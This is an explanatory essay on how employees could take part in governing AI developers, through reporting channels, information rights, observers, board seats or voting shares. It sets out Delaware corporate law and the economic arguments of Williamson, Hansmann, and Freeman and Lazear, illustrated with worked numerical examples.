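# Employee board seats and voting rights at AI developers

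## Board seats, votes and information rights at AI developers

Employee participation in corporate governance gives a company's workers a formal role in controlling it, through board seats, votes, or a right to information that managers might otherwise withhold. The law provides for this in much of Europe. Germany, for instance, gives employees up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. It is rare in the United States, where most of the companies building the most advanced AI systems are based. The question has come up at these companies partly because employees who test an AI system may learn that it is dangerous to the public before the directors do, and long before any regulator does.

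Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds that a model due for release next week gives usable help with cyberattacks, and that the manager in charge has left the finding out of the board's papers. Suppose an accountant at the same company finds that the chief executive is steering contracts to a firm he secretly owns. Neither employee has the authority to act. A right to information might let the engineer check what the managers told the board. A board seat would let the engineer present the finding to the board, which can stop the release, and cast one of perhaps seven or nine votes. Voting shares would let either employee help replace the directors, but probably not until the next annual meeting, after the model's release. People who talk about giving employees "a voice" often don't distinguish between these very different powers.

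### What a board does, and for whom

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever they operate, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders do not run the company, according to the corporate law textbook at Open Casebook. The board normally hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. It also approves the largest decisions, and some of these need the shareholders' consent as well, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law.

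Directors act by majority vote, so a single director cannot halt a release or fire anyone. They also depend heavily on staff for information. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. In the engineer's case, the directors who approved the release based on incomplete papers probably did nothing legally wrong.

Each director owes the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who looks after other people's property. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means finding out enough before deciding. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, gives the usual justification, which is that shareholders hand their money to directors and cannot manage it themselves. This justification does not cover outsiders, such as the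 victims of a cyberattack. Laster (2024), in *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*, a ruling in a case against Meta's directors, read "stockholders" to mean the shareholders of the particular company the directors serve. Directors of an ordinary company may still consider employees or the public, but only as far as doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it warns investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

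In July 2026 a Delaware court gave its fullest answer so far on how much the balancing duty binds directors, in a case that Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running out of cash and took a rescue loan from two existing lenders. The loan could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee of directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike ordinary directors, need not seek the best price when control changes hands. Their balancing decision stands if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person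 of sound judgment would approve it.

So the directors of such a company may hold back a dangerous model at the shareholders' expense. They would have the same protection if they weighed the danger and released the model anyway. The public could not sue, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can enforce the balancing duty (at a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less).

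### What a director can find out, and repeat

A director has far wider access to a company's information than a shareholder does. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets any director examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, it must prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc*, reported on FindLaw, two car-parts companies each owned half of an American sunroof maker, and one of them, Magna, managed it. The sunroof maker's 1998 profits were $2.1 million against a budget of $21 million. Franz-Josef Kortüm, a director and the chief executive of the other owner, demanded to see the books. The company agreed on condition that he tell his own firm nothing, because it suspected that firm of planning to compete. The judge rejected nearly all the conditions, starting from the presumption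 that a sitting director has "unfettered access".

That access extends to legal advice given to the board, as lawyers at Sidley note, and a majority of directors cannot cut off a colleague merely for disagreeing with them. The National Law Review lists three exceptions: an agreement that limits access, advice to a committee on which the director does not sit, and open conflict between the director and the company. The committee exception matters for any employee director because a majority could keep that director away from a subject by assigning it to a committee without them, though it would have to do so openly.

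To inspect company records, a shareholder has to make a sworn demand, state a proper purpose, and show that the records relate specifically to it. The shareholder mostly gets a fixed set of records: minutes, financial statements, and the materials that went to the board for its decisions. The engineer's missing test result would not be among them because the manager never sent it to the board, but a director could ask for it.

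But a director who learns of it may not be free to pass it on. Carl Icahn, an activist investor, held about 1.4% of the gene-sequencing company Illumina through his funds and got one of his nominees elected to its board in 2023. The funds then sued other Illumina directors, using confidential board material from the nominee in their complaint. The court struck out those passages in January 2024. Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information* says that a director may share the company's privileged communications with a shareholder if the shareholder has the right, by contract or voting power, to appoint the director, or if the director is also the shareholder's controller or fiduciary. Icahn's funds had only nominated a candidate, which is not enough, whereas Kortüm's firm had appointed him by right.

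Employees who elect a director vote as employees, not as shareholders, so the director should probably expect the strict rule to apply and tell them nothing about what the board discusses. Employees who held a class of shares with the right to choose that director would have a better argument for being told.

Lawyers at Weil point out that a director whom one shareholder appoints under a contract still owes duties to all the shareholders, and Delaware judges have repeatedly rejected the idea that directors may serve the group that appointed them. In Michigan, after the car workers' union UAW invested in a broadcasting company and named two of its directors, a plaintiff accused the two of pursuing the union's political aims instead of profit. The law firm Honigman describes the case as unusual.

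### A director's vote and a shareholder's vote

Directors vote on what the company does and must vote in the company's interest. Shareholders mainly elect the directors, and may generally vote in their own interest. By default, each share carries one vote, the candidates with the most votes win, and holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director without giving a reason.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Even a board's formal decision may not be final. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back in his job five days later after pressure from investors and staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

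### Forms of participation, from weakest to strongest

**A reporting channel**, such as a hotline or a named director, lets an employee send a concern upwards. It gives the employee no say in decisions and no information, except perhaps about what became of the report. The employee's legal exposure is the same as that of any employee who handles confidential material. Its usefulness depends on who receives the report. An engineer whose manager buried a finding gets no help from a channel that leads back to that manager.

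An **information right** is an enforceable right to receive information, without a say in the decision. For example, it might let elected staff representatives see safety test results before a release, or the summary that went to the board. Holders must keep what they learn confidential. Delaware's inspection rules apply to directors and shareholders, so other employees need a contract or another law to give them this right. Employees who own shares can inspect records as shareholders, but only for a purpose related to being a shareholder, and concern about public safety may not qualify.

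**A board observer** has a contractual right to attend board meetings and read board papers, but no vote. Observers hear the board's discussions firsthand and can often join in. They do not normally owe a director's fiduciary duties, which leaves them freer to speak for the staff. But they lack a director's right to inspect company records, and the contract often lets the board exclude them from parts of meetings, especially when it is receiving legal advice.

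Giving employees **a minority of voting seats** makes one or more of them full directors. Each employee director gets the same information as the other directors, can demand company records, and has one vote, which changes the outcome only when the other directors are divided. Like any director, they can be sued for disloyalty or carelessness. They may also have to recuse themselves from decisions about pay or layoffs.

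How secure an employee director's seat is depends on how the company's rules are written. If ordinary shareholders elect the director, they can also remove them. A company can avoid this by creating a class of shares with the right to elect its own director, whom only that class can remove without cause. If the rules require the director to be a current employee, a chief executive who can fire them may also be able to force them off the board.

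Holding half the board seats would give employees a veto. A Delaware board acts by majority, so a tied vote fails. Employee directors voting together could block a release or a chief executive's pay, but they could not pass anything on their own. They would have the same access to information and the same liability as other directors. Delaware lets a company's certificate give one director more than one vote, which would break ties. Similarly, at Germany's largest companies, the chair of the supervisory board has a casting vote, and the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair.

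**Shares with votes** come last because a majority of them can choose the whole board. A small holding gives employees much less influence than a single board seat. Employees with 20% of the votes would elect nobody against a united 80%, which could outvote them for every seat. If a company adopts cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate, a block with more than 1/(N + 1) of the votes is sure of one seat, where N is the number of seats up for election. With seven seats, that is just over 12.5%. Employee shareholders can see only the information available to shareholders, and they generally risk no more than the value of their shares. Some share classes carry fewer rights. Anthropic's Class E shares, for employees other than the co-founders, have votes on limited matters and no claim on profits.

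### Whose interests, and which danger

Shareholders receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Employees have wages, careers and skills at stake, and at AI developers often shares too. People outside the company may be harmed by what it builds, though they hold neither shares nor jobs in it. Delaying a risky model might protect outsiders but cost shareholders money, including employees who hold shares. Replacing staff with AI would instead set shareholders' interests against employees'. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, contrasts two views of that conflict. On a strict shareholder view, only contracts and employment law protect employees. On the rival view, directors mediate among everyone who contributes to the company.

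Safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the harm that a developer's systems could do. They fit awkwardly into employee representation because their work mostly concerns people outside the company.

The engineer and the accountant illustrate two different dangers. The board of the engineer's company lacks information, and supplying it might be enough to solve the problem. The accountant's company may have managers whom nobody can stop. Economists and lawyers call its chief executive's conduct managerial expropriation, which means that managers use their control of a company to take or waste value that belongs to others, through self-dealing, excess pay, empire-building or broken promises. Telling the board helps only if the board is willing to act, and if it isn't, someone needs the power to replace it. Which arrangement a person prefers depends largely on how much weight they give to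 each danger.

Some people would give employees an enforceable right to information but keep votes for shareholders, on the view that shareholders have no other protection against expropriation. Others would let employees elect directors with full votes, because managers can ignore people who have only a right to information. A third group would reserve a seat for safety staff, who know most about the dangers a revenue-focused board is likely to miss. A fourth would have a nonprofit or a trust choose the board, since shareholders and employees may both profit from a release that harms everyone else.

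## The case for shareholder votes and employee information rights

People who would give employees information and leave the votes with shareholders draw mostly on Oliver Williamson, an economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize for his work on why companies and contracts take the forms they do. He published the argument in "Corporate Governance", a 1984 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, and reworked it as a chapter of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the chapter, he was answering scholars who wanted company boards to represent everyone with a stake in the company. The political scientist Robert Dahl had described a board with a third of its seats for employees, a third for consumers and a third for governments, which left none for shareholders. The law professor Clyde Summers had pointed out that employees may put more into a company through years of service than many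 shareholders do, and may find it harder to leave.

Williamson accepted that employees often invest a great deal in a company. He asked whether employees and shareholders could each protect their investments without a vote.

### Who can do without a vote

Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything when they write a contract, and that some will take advantage of whatever it leaves open. This matters more to people who would lose more by leaving. He used *k* for the amount of firm-specific investment, which loses much of its value outside one company. A programmer who works only in widely used languages has a *k* of about zero. One who has spent five years on a company's private software has a larger *k*, and the company could exploit that.

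He used *s* for a person's protection. If *s* is zero they have none, and if *s* equals *k* they have all they need. People with a lot at risk and no protection charge more for dealing with the company, so the company has a selfish reason to protect them.

Williamson called the case for giving employees with general skills a say over investment and output "clearly mistaken", because they can leave and the company can replace them. He conceded in a footnote that this assumes they find new work easily and ignores the burden that moving puts on them and their families. Employees with company-specific skills do need protection, but he thought they should get it by bargaining for terms that fit their situation, such as severance pay or a grievance procedure, in their agreement with the company. He argued that lenders can keep their loans short or secure them with a building they can sell, and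 that suppliers who build special equipment can ask for payment as the work goes on. All of these groups can also ask for better terms when their contracts come up for renewal.

Shareholders can do almost none of this. They invest for the life of the company, and their contract never comes up for renewal. Managers may steal the money or spend it on things that are worth little to anyone else. Shareholders have no claim to a particular asset that they could repossess, and if the company fails they are paid last. A single shareholder can sell, but the buyer takes over the same risk, so shareholders as a group cannot leave.

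Founders could use their own money, or that of friends and family who know them, but this would not raise very much. Outsiders have more to invest, but they risk having managers expropriate their money. Williamson's solution is a board that shareholders elect, which can see internal performance figures, see important proposals before managers act on them, order an audit, and replace the managers. Investors who have this protection will accept a lower return, so the company gains too.

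This case for shareholder votes rests on shareholders having no better protection, not on their owning the company in some deep sense or deserving more than anyone else. Someone else in the same position could therefore claim a vote too. Williamson accepted this for banks. He thought a bank that had lent heavily to a company in trouble might deserve a voting seat until the company recovered, because its position was much like a shareholder's.

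Williamson also thought that directors from extra voting groups would have to learn the whole business, and that they would bring everyday complaints to a board that should be thinking about strategy. Worse, a group that had already struck a bargain with the company could use its seat to reopen it. Staff who agreed their pay in January might offer their votes for an acquisition in June in return for a raise. Groups could also trade votes with each other, or spend the company's money on "worthy causes" they favoured. Williamson did not have AI safety in mind, but a shareholder who lost money when employee directors delayed a release might well count the delay as one of these causes.

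### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer sells $1 billion of shares and spends the money on a computing cluster that is worth $1 billion while the company runs it but would resell for $400 million. If investors can vote to close the company and sell the cluster, managers can take up to $600 million through excess pay and pet projects before closing becomes the better choice for investors. Without votes, investors cannot close the company, so the whole $1 billion is at risk.

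An engineer at the company earns $500,000 a year in salary and bonus and has an offer from a rival for 95% of that, or $475,000. The company could cut the engineer's pay by up to $25,000 a year before the rival's offer became better. Over three years, the engineer stands to lose up to $75,000, or 5% of the $1.5 million they would otherwise earn.

If investors without votes see a 10% chance of losing the $600 million, their expected loss is $60 million, and they will want compensation for it. If electing the board cuts the chance to 2%, their expected loss falls to $12 million, and the company can offer them $48 million less. The engineer's expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $75,000 is $7,500, so removing the risk entirely would barely change the pay that the engineer would accept.

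If a company borrows $400 million against a computing cluster and raises the other $600 million from shareholders, a forced sale that brings in $400 million repays the lenders in full and leaves the shareholders with nothing. The lenders therefore have little need for a vote. This is why Williamson expected companies to use more shareholder money for assets that are hard to put to another use.

So far the numbers overwhelmingly favour him. But engineers at AI developers often receive much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and they forfeit any unvested shares if they leave. Suppose this engineer has $1.5 million of unvested shares, all due to vest within three years. Staying is now worth $3 million, while leaving is still worth $1.425 million.

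| | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Loss | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in the cluster | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million | 60% |
| Engineer, salary and bonus only | $1.5 million | $1.425 million | $75,000 | 5% |
| Engineer with unvested shares | $3 million | $1.425 million | $1.575 million | 52.5% |
| Same engineer, rival replaces 80% of the shares | $3 million | $2.625 million | $375,000 | 12.5% |
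| Same engineer, fired but allowed to keep the shares | $3 million | $2.925 million | $75,000 | 2.5% |

The engineer's percentage loss is now close to the investors', but it may hurt the engineer more. An investor who put 1% of their savings into the company would lose 0.6% of those savings, while the engineer might lose most of what they hoped to own.

But the size of the loss doesn't settle who should vote, because Williamson would still ask what other protection the engineer could get. A rival company that wants to hire the engineer might replace most of the shares. The engineer could also negotiate a contract under which all the shares vest immediately after a dismissal without good reason, which would bring the loss back to $75,000.

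Neither remedy helps if managers run the company badly and the shares become worthless. In that case the engineer is in the same position as any other shareholder, and by Williamson's own reasoning should have a vote. But that vote would be proportional to the engineer's shares, and $1.5 million of shares in a $10 billion company is 0.015% of it. Restricted stock units, the most common kind of unvested award, carry no vote until they become shares, so the engineer has no vote in the years when the potential loss is greatest.

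I think the example also exposes a weak point in Williamson's reliance on leaving.

He treated leaving as an employee's basic protection, but an engineer who resigns in protest over a release gives up the unvested shares. Companies grant such shares to keep people, so they are unlikely to let employees who resign over a disagreement take the shares with them. Unless a rival makes up the difference, resigning would cost this engineer $1.575 million, and the engineer may decide to stay quiet instead.

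### What information would do

Williamson distinguished voting board members, who approve decisions and judge how the company performs, from informational members, who see the company's plans and the evidence behind them but do not vote on investments or management. He thought informational membership could suit employees, and that it "can be especially important during periods of actual or alleged adversity".

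Williamson's reasoning was about pay. A company that asks its staff to accept a pay cut will say times are bad whether or not they are. If the staff can't check, they may refuse a cut that would have saved their jobs. A representative who has seen the accounts can tell them whether to believe the company. Williamson's example was Douglas Fraser, the head of the car workers' union, who sat on Chrysler's board while the company recovered from near collapse. Williamson also cited the Japanese economist Masahiko Aoki, who thought the real value of codetermination lay in sharing accurate information.

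At an AI developer, information often needs to go from employees to the board, as with the engineer's missing test result. Williamson's informational member would still help, because that person could tell the board what was missing. But they would need access to test results as well as financial accounts, which is more than Williamson had in mind.

He also expected these members to be ordinary directors who understood that they should not try to decide things. Some employers feared that the members would try anyway. Making them board observers by contract would remove that fear, but observers would lack a director's legal right to inspect company records.

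He did not give managers an automatic claim to a vote either. In his account the board exists mainly to protect shareholders and "secondarily" to safeguard the contract between the company and its managers. He noted the complaint that managers already have too much influence over boards, but set it aside and proposed to examine managers the same way he had examined everyone else. His critics can therefore ask why a board that safeguards the chief executive's contract should not also safeguard those of senior researchers.

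One objection is that if information is enough for employees, it should be enough for shareholders too. Williamson discussed an attempt by the economist George Stigler to measure how disclosure affects shareholders. Stigler compared American industrial shares issued in 1923–28, before the Securities and Exchange Commission existed to enforce disclosure, with shares issued in 1949–55. After three years, the earlier issues stood at about 56% of their starting value relative to the market, and the later ones at about 73%. After five years, the figures were about 59% and 70%. Stigler concluded that the regulator had made no difference, since the gap was statistically significant in only two of the five years. Williamson replied that Stigler did not need significance tests, because he had measured every issue above a certain size, not a sample. The figures are consistent with disclosure helping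 investors somewhat, but the two periods differed in many other ways, and Williamson thought the effect of such measures was difficult to gauge.

Shareholder votes have problems too. Williamson (2011), in *Corporate Governance*, acknowledged "huge disparities" between the board in his theory, which vigilantly protects shareholders, and actual boards. At developers whose founders control most of the votes, the other shareholders may be unable to change the outcome. This weakens the claim that shareholder voting protects investors, but it does not by itself show that employees would protect them better.

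### If employee seats paid, would companies offer them?

In *Rights and Production Functions* (1979), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling compared cooperatives and professional partnerships, which people set up voluntarily, with companies that the law requires to include employees in management. Shareholders have always been free to offer employees board seats, but they rarely do, and governments have had to compel them. Jensen and Meckling inferred that the arrangement costs more than it is worth.

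A hypothetical example shows why this argument is serious. Suppose a company's employees would value board seats at $20 million a year, and the seats would cost shareholders $12 million a year in slower and worse decisions. The company could offer the seats in exchange for a $16 million cut in annual pay. Employees and shareholders would each come out $4 million ahead, and no law would be necessary. If the seats cost shareholders $30 million, no such deal could benefit both sides, and a law requiring the seats would cost shareholders more than it gave employees.

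American proposals would also make employee board representation mandatory. Dammann and Eidenmüller (2021), in *Codetermination*, describe two senators' plans for large companies. Elizabeth Warren would have employees elect 40% of the board, and Bernie Sanders would have them elect 45%. Dammann and Eidenmüller consider the German system, which both plans resemble, a poor fit for American companies.

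Employee directors could be valuable and still be rare, because managers have a good deal of influence over what a company offers and may not want a director who knows what goes on below them. A 1982 law review note claimed that union directors would benefit shareholders by making it harder for managers to run a company for their own benefit. Williamson asked why no perceptive shareholder had arranged this, and suggested ignorance, entrenched managers or costs that the note had overlooked, without choosing between them. If the reason is entrenched managers, the rarity of employee directors is very weak evidence about their value.

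Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear later gave another reason. A seat may make the company more productive and still leave shareholders worse off, because employees use it to claim a larger share. The argument also counts only costs and benefits to the people making the deal. If an employee director stopped a release that would have hurt the public, neither the staff nor the shareholders would necessarily gain, so neither would pay for the seat.

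The argument has some force against AI developers in particular, because their founders have adopted unusual governance structures. Anthropic, for example, gave a trust the power to elect most of its directors. Founders willing to do that could have given board seats to employees if they had wanted to, so habit does little to explain why they didn't.

### The cost of disagreement

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, agrees that employees have a real claim to control but thinks giving it to them would be a mistake in most companies. According to a post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025), workers have this claim because they make firm-specific investments, sometimes have a stake much like a shareholder's, and know a lot about what is happening in the business. But they disagree with shareholders and with each other, which makes decisions slow and expensive.

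Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, separates the costs of dealing with a company by contract from the costs of owning it. People who deal by contract may be locked in or know less than the other side. Owners must bear risk, control managers, and reach decisions with one another. Ownership should go to the group that minimizes the total of these costs.

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), quoted by the economics blog antidismal (2018), Hansmann applied this to codetermination. Employees with very different jobs already find it hard to govern a company on their own, he wrote, so it would be surprising if elections and board votes could also settle the more serious conflicts between employees and investors. He claimed only that German experience "does not clearly belie that expectation". Elsewhere in the book, antidismal notes, he gives lock-in as a reason for workers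 to own a company, so he was weighing these difficulties against a benefit he took seriously.

Voting can go wrong when people want different things. Suppose an AI developer's staff must choose how to spend some spare money, and they fall into three equal groups. Researchers want computing power first, then safety testing, then higher pay. Safety staff want testing, then pay, then computing power. Sales staff want pay, then computing power, then testing. If they vote on two options at a time, computing power beats testing with the votes of researchers and sales staff, testing beats pay with the votes of researchers and safety staff, and pay beats computing power with the votes of safety and sales staff. Because every option loses to another, the result depends on the order of the votes. Whoever sets that order, quite likely a manager, therefore decides the result.

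Shareholders mostly avoid this because nearly all of them want their shares to be worth more. Even when they disagree about how to raise the shares' value, they can agree on whether it has risen.

Hansmann (1998) argues in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* that employee ownership succeeds only if the people in control have very similar interests. Law firms are the standard example, since their partners do similar work and share the profits. A small AI laboratory with a hundred researchers who hold similar amounts of shares comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but a developer that also employs sales teams, data centre technicians, lawyers and policy staff does not.

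Shareholders of AI developers have less similar interests than Hansmann's theory assumes. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so each may gain as a supplier from spending that doesn't benefit the other shareholders. Founders may care more about keeping control than about the share price. Hansmann's argument still counts against employee votes at a large developer, but it favors shareholders less there than at an ordinary listed company.

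### People who are neither staff nor shareholders

Williamson, Jensen, Meckling and Hansmann were mainly concerned with people who choose to deal with a company. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model made no such choice, so they have no contract with the developer that could be improved.

Shareholder votes may encourage a developer to take risks that fall mostly on outsiders. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion can make $200 million by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. Even if the courts make the company pay all it can, the shareholders lose at most $10 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million and they come out $100 million ahead on average. Outsiders bear the $40 billion of damage that the company can't pay for, an expected loss of $400 million.

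Employee votes would not obviously change the decision. The engineer with 0.015% of the company also gains about $15,000 from the release. Many engineers would still vote against it, out of conscience or because they would bear the consequences along with everyone else. But a board seat only gives them the chance to do so, and large shareholdings give them a financial reason to vote for the release.

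Defenders of shareholder votes reply that the government should protect outsiders. Williamson made this argument about pollution. A factory has no contract with its neighbours, so the community imposes one by taxing the pollution or by making limits on it a condition of doing business. For products whose harm to health appears only later, he suggested an agency to screen them and receive complaints. The directors can then run the company within rules that apply equally to its competitors. Equal rules are an advantage because a developer whose employee directors hold back a dangerous model may lose customers to one whose directors do not.

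In the example, a charge of $400 million would turn the shareholders' gain of $100 million into a loss of $300 million, so they would vote against the release themselves. But the regulator has to know that the risk is 1%. If the company reports 0.1%, the charge falls to $40 million, the shareholders expect to gain $60 million, and the release goes ahead.

Williamson wrote that companies often have the knowledge a regulator needs and may disclose it selectively or distort it. He thought a public representative on the board could reduce the deception, but feared that this would turn the company into a political battleground. He preferred penalties for misleading the authorities, together with moral pressure, though he was not confident about this and wrote that there might be "no unambiguously good choices" in this area.

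Penalties for false risk reports work only if someone finds out, and the staff who measured the risk are the most likely to know that a report is false. This is the best argument for giving safety staff an information right, even if Williamson is entirely right about votes. The right would have to include permission to tell the regulator, because an employee representative who must keep the true figure confidential cannot correct the one the company sent.

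## The case for employee directors with full votes

An employee representative with an information right can read a model's test results, and perhaps pass them to a regulator, but managers can still release the model over the representative's objections. Supporters of employee directors want employees to hold some of the board's votes. Their economic argument is that employees have more to lose than Williamson allowed, and that they hold back what they know unless they have some power over how it is used. Their democratic argument is that people who work under a company's rules should help choose who makes them.

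### Promises that nobody wrote down

Williamson expected employees with company-specific skills to protect themselves by bargaining for written terms. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers, in "Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers" (1988), pointed out that companies also make unwritten promises. Young workers may accept low pay because everyone understands that pay rises with age. Managers who care about their reputation keep this promise, but a buyer can take over the company, replace the managers, cut older workers' pay and keep the difference. Some of the shareholders' gain from a takeover would then come from the employees. Shleifer and Summers's main example was Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in the 1980s. They estimated that union members gave up more in wages than the shareholders gained from the premium Icahn paid.

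The promise may have nothing to do with money. After employees protested against a military contract in 2018, Google published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the commitment from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. An engineer who turned down other offers because of the commitment, and then spent years learning Google's private systems, would have lost something severance pay wouldn't make up for. The engineer probably couldn't have had the commitment written into an employment contract either, since no company would let one person's contract decide which customers it serves.

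If shareholders elect the whole board, directors have little reason to object when breaking a promise to employees raises the share price. An employee director would at least have a reason to object and could vote against the decision. Shleifer and Summers did not themselves propose employee directors.

In "A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law" (1999), the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout described a company as a team whose members all put in things they cannot easily take out again. For example, investors, engineers and safety testers may all contribute to an AI model, and nobody can work out afterwards how much of its value came from each. If the team fixes everyone's share in advance, people have little reason to work hard, but if it waits until the money comes in, they waste effort fighting over it. Blair and Stout thought the team solves this by giving control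 to a board that settles the members' competing claims and answers to none of them.

This theory gives employees the same kind of claim on the company as shareholders, but it is an awkward argument for employee directors because Blair and Stout valued the board for its independence from everyone on the team, including shareholders, whose voting power they considered weak in practice. Advocates of employee seats can reply that shareholders elect the board, so one member of the team already chooses the board that is supposed to be independent. This reply is stronger at a company with a few large shareholders than at one with thousands of small ones.

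### Why owners turn down a bigger surplus

Jensen and Meckling inferred that employee directors do companies more harm than good, because few companies have them voluntarily. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) showed how companies could refuse an arrangement that would make them more productive. A works council is a body that employees elect to deal with management over how the workplace runs. Most western European countries require larger workplaces to allow one, and give it rights to information and consultation. Councils do not sit on the board, but Freeman and Lazear stated their central result for any institution that gives employees power inside a company.

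In their model, the surplus is the value the company creates beyond what its people and money could earn elsewhere. As employees gain power, the surplus rises at first, because managers make better decisions when they know what employees know, and then falls once managers lose too much control. The employees' share of the surplus keeps rising, because more power puts them in a stronger bargaining position.

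Suppose a company has a surplus of 100, of which employees get 20% and the owners get 80%. Board seats for employees would raise the surplus to 120 and the employees' share to 40%. Employees would get 48 instead of 20, but the owners would get 72 instead of 80, so the owners would refuse. They would agree only if the employees' share stayed below a third, because two thirds of 120 is 80.

The table extends the example to other amounts of power. All the figures are invented, but they follow the shape of Freeman and Lazear's curves.

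| Employee power | Surplus | Employees' share | Employees get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Consultation only | 112 | 25% | 28 | 84 |
| A minority of board seats | 120 | 40% | 48 | 72 |
| Half the board | 110 | 55% | 60.5 | 49.5 |
| A majority of the board | 90 | 65% | 58.5 | 31.5 |

Left to themselves, the owners would choose consultation, which produces 8 less than the maximum surplus, and employees would choose half the board, which produces 10 less. Even consultation may not happen, because elections and meetings cost money. If they cost 6, the surplus under consultation falls from 112 to 106, and the owners' three-quarter share is 79.5. That is slightly less than they get with no arrangement, so they would not introduce consultation, although the company as a whole would be better off with it.

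Jensen and Meckling would ask why the employees don't pay the owners for their seats. In the example, employees gain 28 from a minority of the seats and the owners lose 8, so a payment of 18 would leave each side 10 better off. Freeman and Lazear admit in a footnote that their model rules out such a deal, because the two sides can adjust only employee power, which determines both the size of the surplus and how it is divided.

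The main disagreement is over whether companies and employees could make this deal in practice. Williamson worried that employees who had settled their pay would use a board seat to reopen the settlement. If owners share this worry, they won't offer seats in exchange for lower pay, because employees could use the seats to win the money back the next year. Managers told Freeman that works councils do behave like this, and that some in Germany had traded their legal right to approve holiday schedules or redundancy plans for better pay. Companies might therefore not offer board seats even when employee directors would be worth having.

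Freeman and Lazear's remedy is to settle pay separately. If an agreement fixed the employees' share at 20% regardless of their power, a surplus of 120 would give the owners 96 and the employees 24, and both sides would want the arrangement that produces that surplus. European countries approximate this by setting most pay in industry-wide agreements. American AI developers negotiate pay individually, with no industry agreement to limit what employees could win through a board seat, so their owners have more reason than most to refuse one.

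In the 1920s, many American companies voluntarily set up councils that let employees advise managers but not see the company's accounts. At their peak, these councils covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Freeman and Lazear think many of the managers were sincere. Still, most companies abandoned their councils over the next decade, and many withdrew the councils' limited powers and cut wages unilaterally when business got worse. Employees at an AI developer might expect similar treatment if a voluntary safety council got in the way of an important release.

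This explains why useful employee directors might be rare, but it doesn't show that they are useful. Freeman and Lazear assumed that some employee power raises the surplus. They knew of no statistical study showing that councils did this by improving the flow of information. They relied largely on interviews with managers in the winter of 1991–92, along with a study that linked effective consultation committees in Japan to higher profits. Their model also doesn't support giving employees as much power as possible, since employees would take too much if the choice were theirs.

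### What employees keep to themselves

Part of Freeman and Lazear's analysis supports giving employees a right to information without votes. Like Williamson, they were thinking of employees who cannot check whether bad news is true.

An AI developer's managers might say that a rival is about to release a better model and that everyone must work weekends. Suppose employees value a normal week at 10, a week with weekend work at 6, and losing their jobs at 2. If four out of five of these warnings are false, refusing every time gives them 8.4 on average and agreeing every time gives them 6, so they refuse. The company then fails when a warning is true. If employees could check whether each warning was true, they would work weekends only in real emergencies and average 9.2, and the company would survive.

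But if 60% of the alarms are real, refusing averages only 5.2, so employees always agree. The company then gets unpaid weekend work from false alarms, which it would lose by opening its books. Managers who are unsure which kind of workforce they have will disclose too little. Freeman and Lazear concluded that a legal duty to disclose could create value that companies would not create voluntarily.

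Companies also need information from their employees, and Freeman and Lazear concluded that employees will give it honestly only if they have some power over how the company uses it. Suppose a developer asks its researchers how much salary they would give up for an extra month a year on their own projects, which would cost the company $15,000 per researcher. Most would give up to $16,000, but one would give up to $30,000. If that researcher tells the truth, the company can cut their pay by nearly $30,000 and keep almost all the benefit. So the researcher says $16,000 too, and the company never learns that more time on their own projects for a larger pay cut would suit them both.

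The same reasoning applies to an engineer who discovers that software could do half the team's testing, or that the team's model has a flaw that would take months to fix. Managers might respond by cutting the team or cancelling the project, and the engineer has less to fear if employee directors can vote on the response. Many safety staff, by contrast, want to report a danger but worry that nobody will act on it, so they need power whether or not it makes them more honest.

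Freeman and Lazear also argued, without a formal model, that a say over layoffs makes employees more secure, and that secure employees invest more in skills useful only to their company because they expect to stay long enough to benefit.

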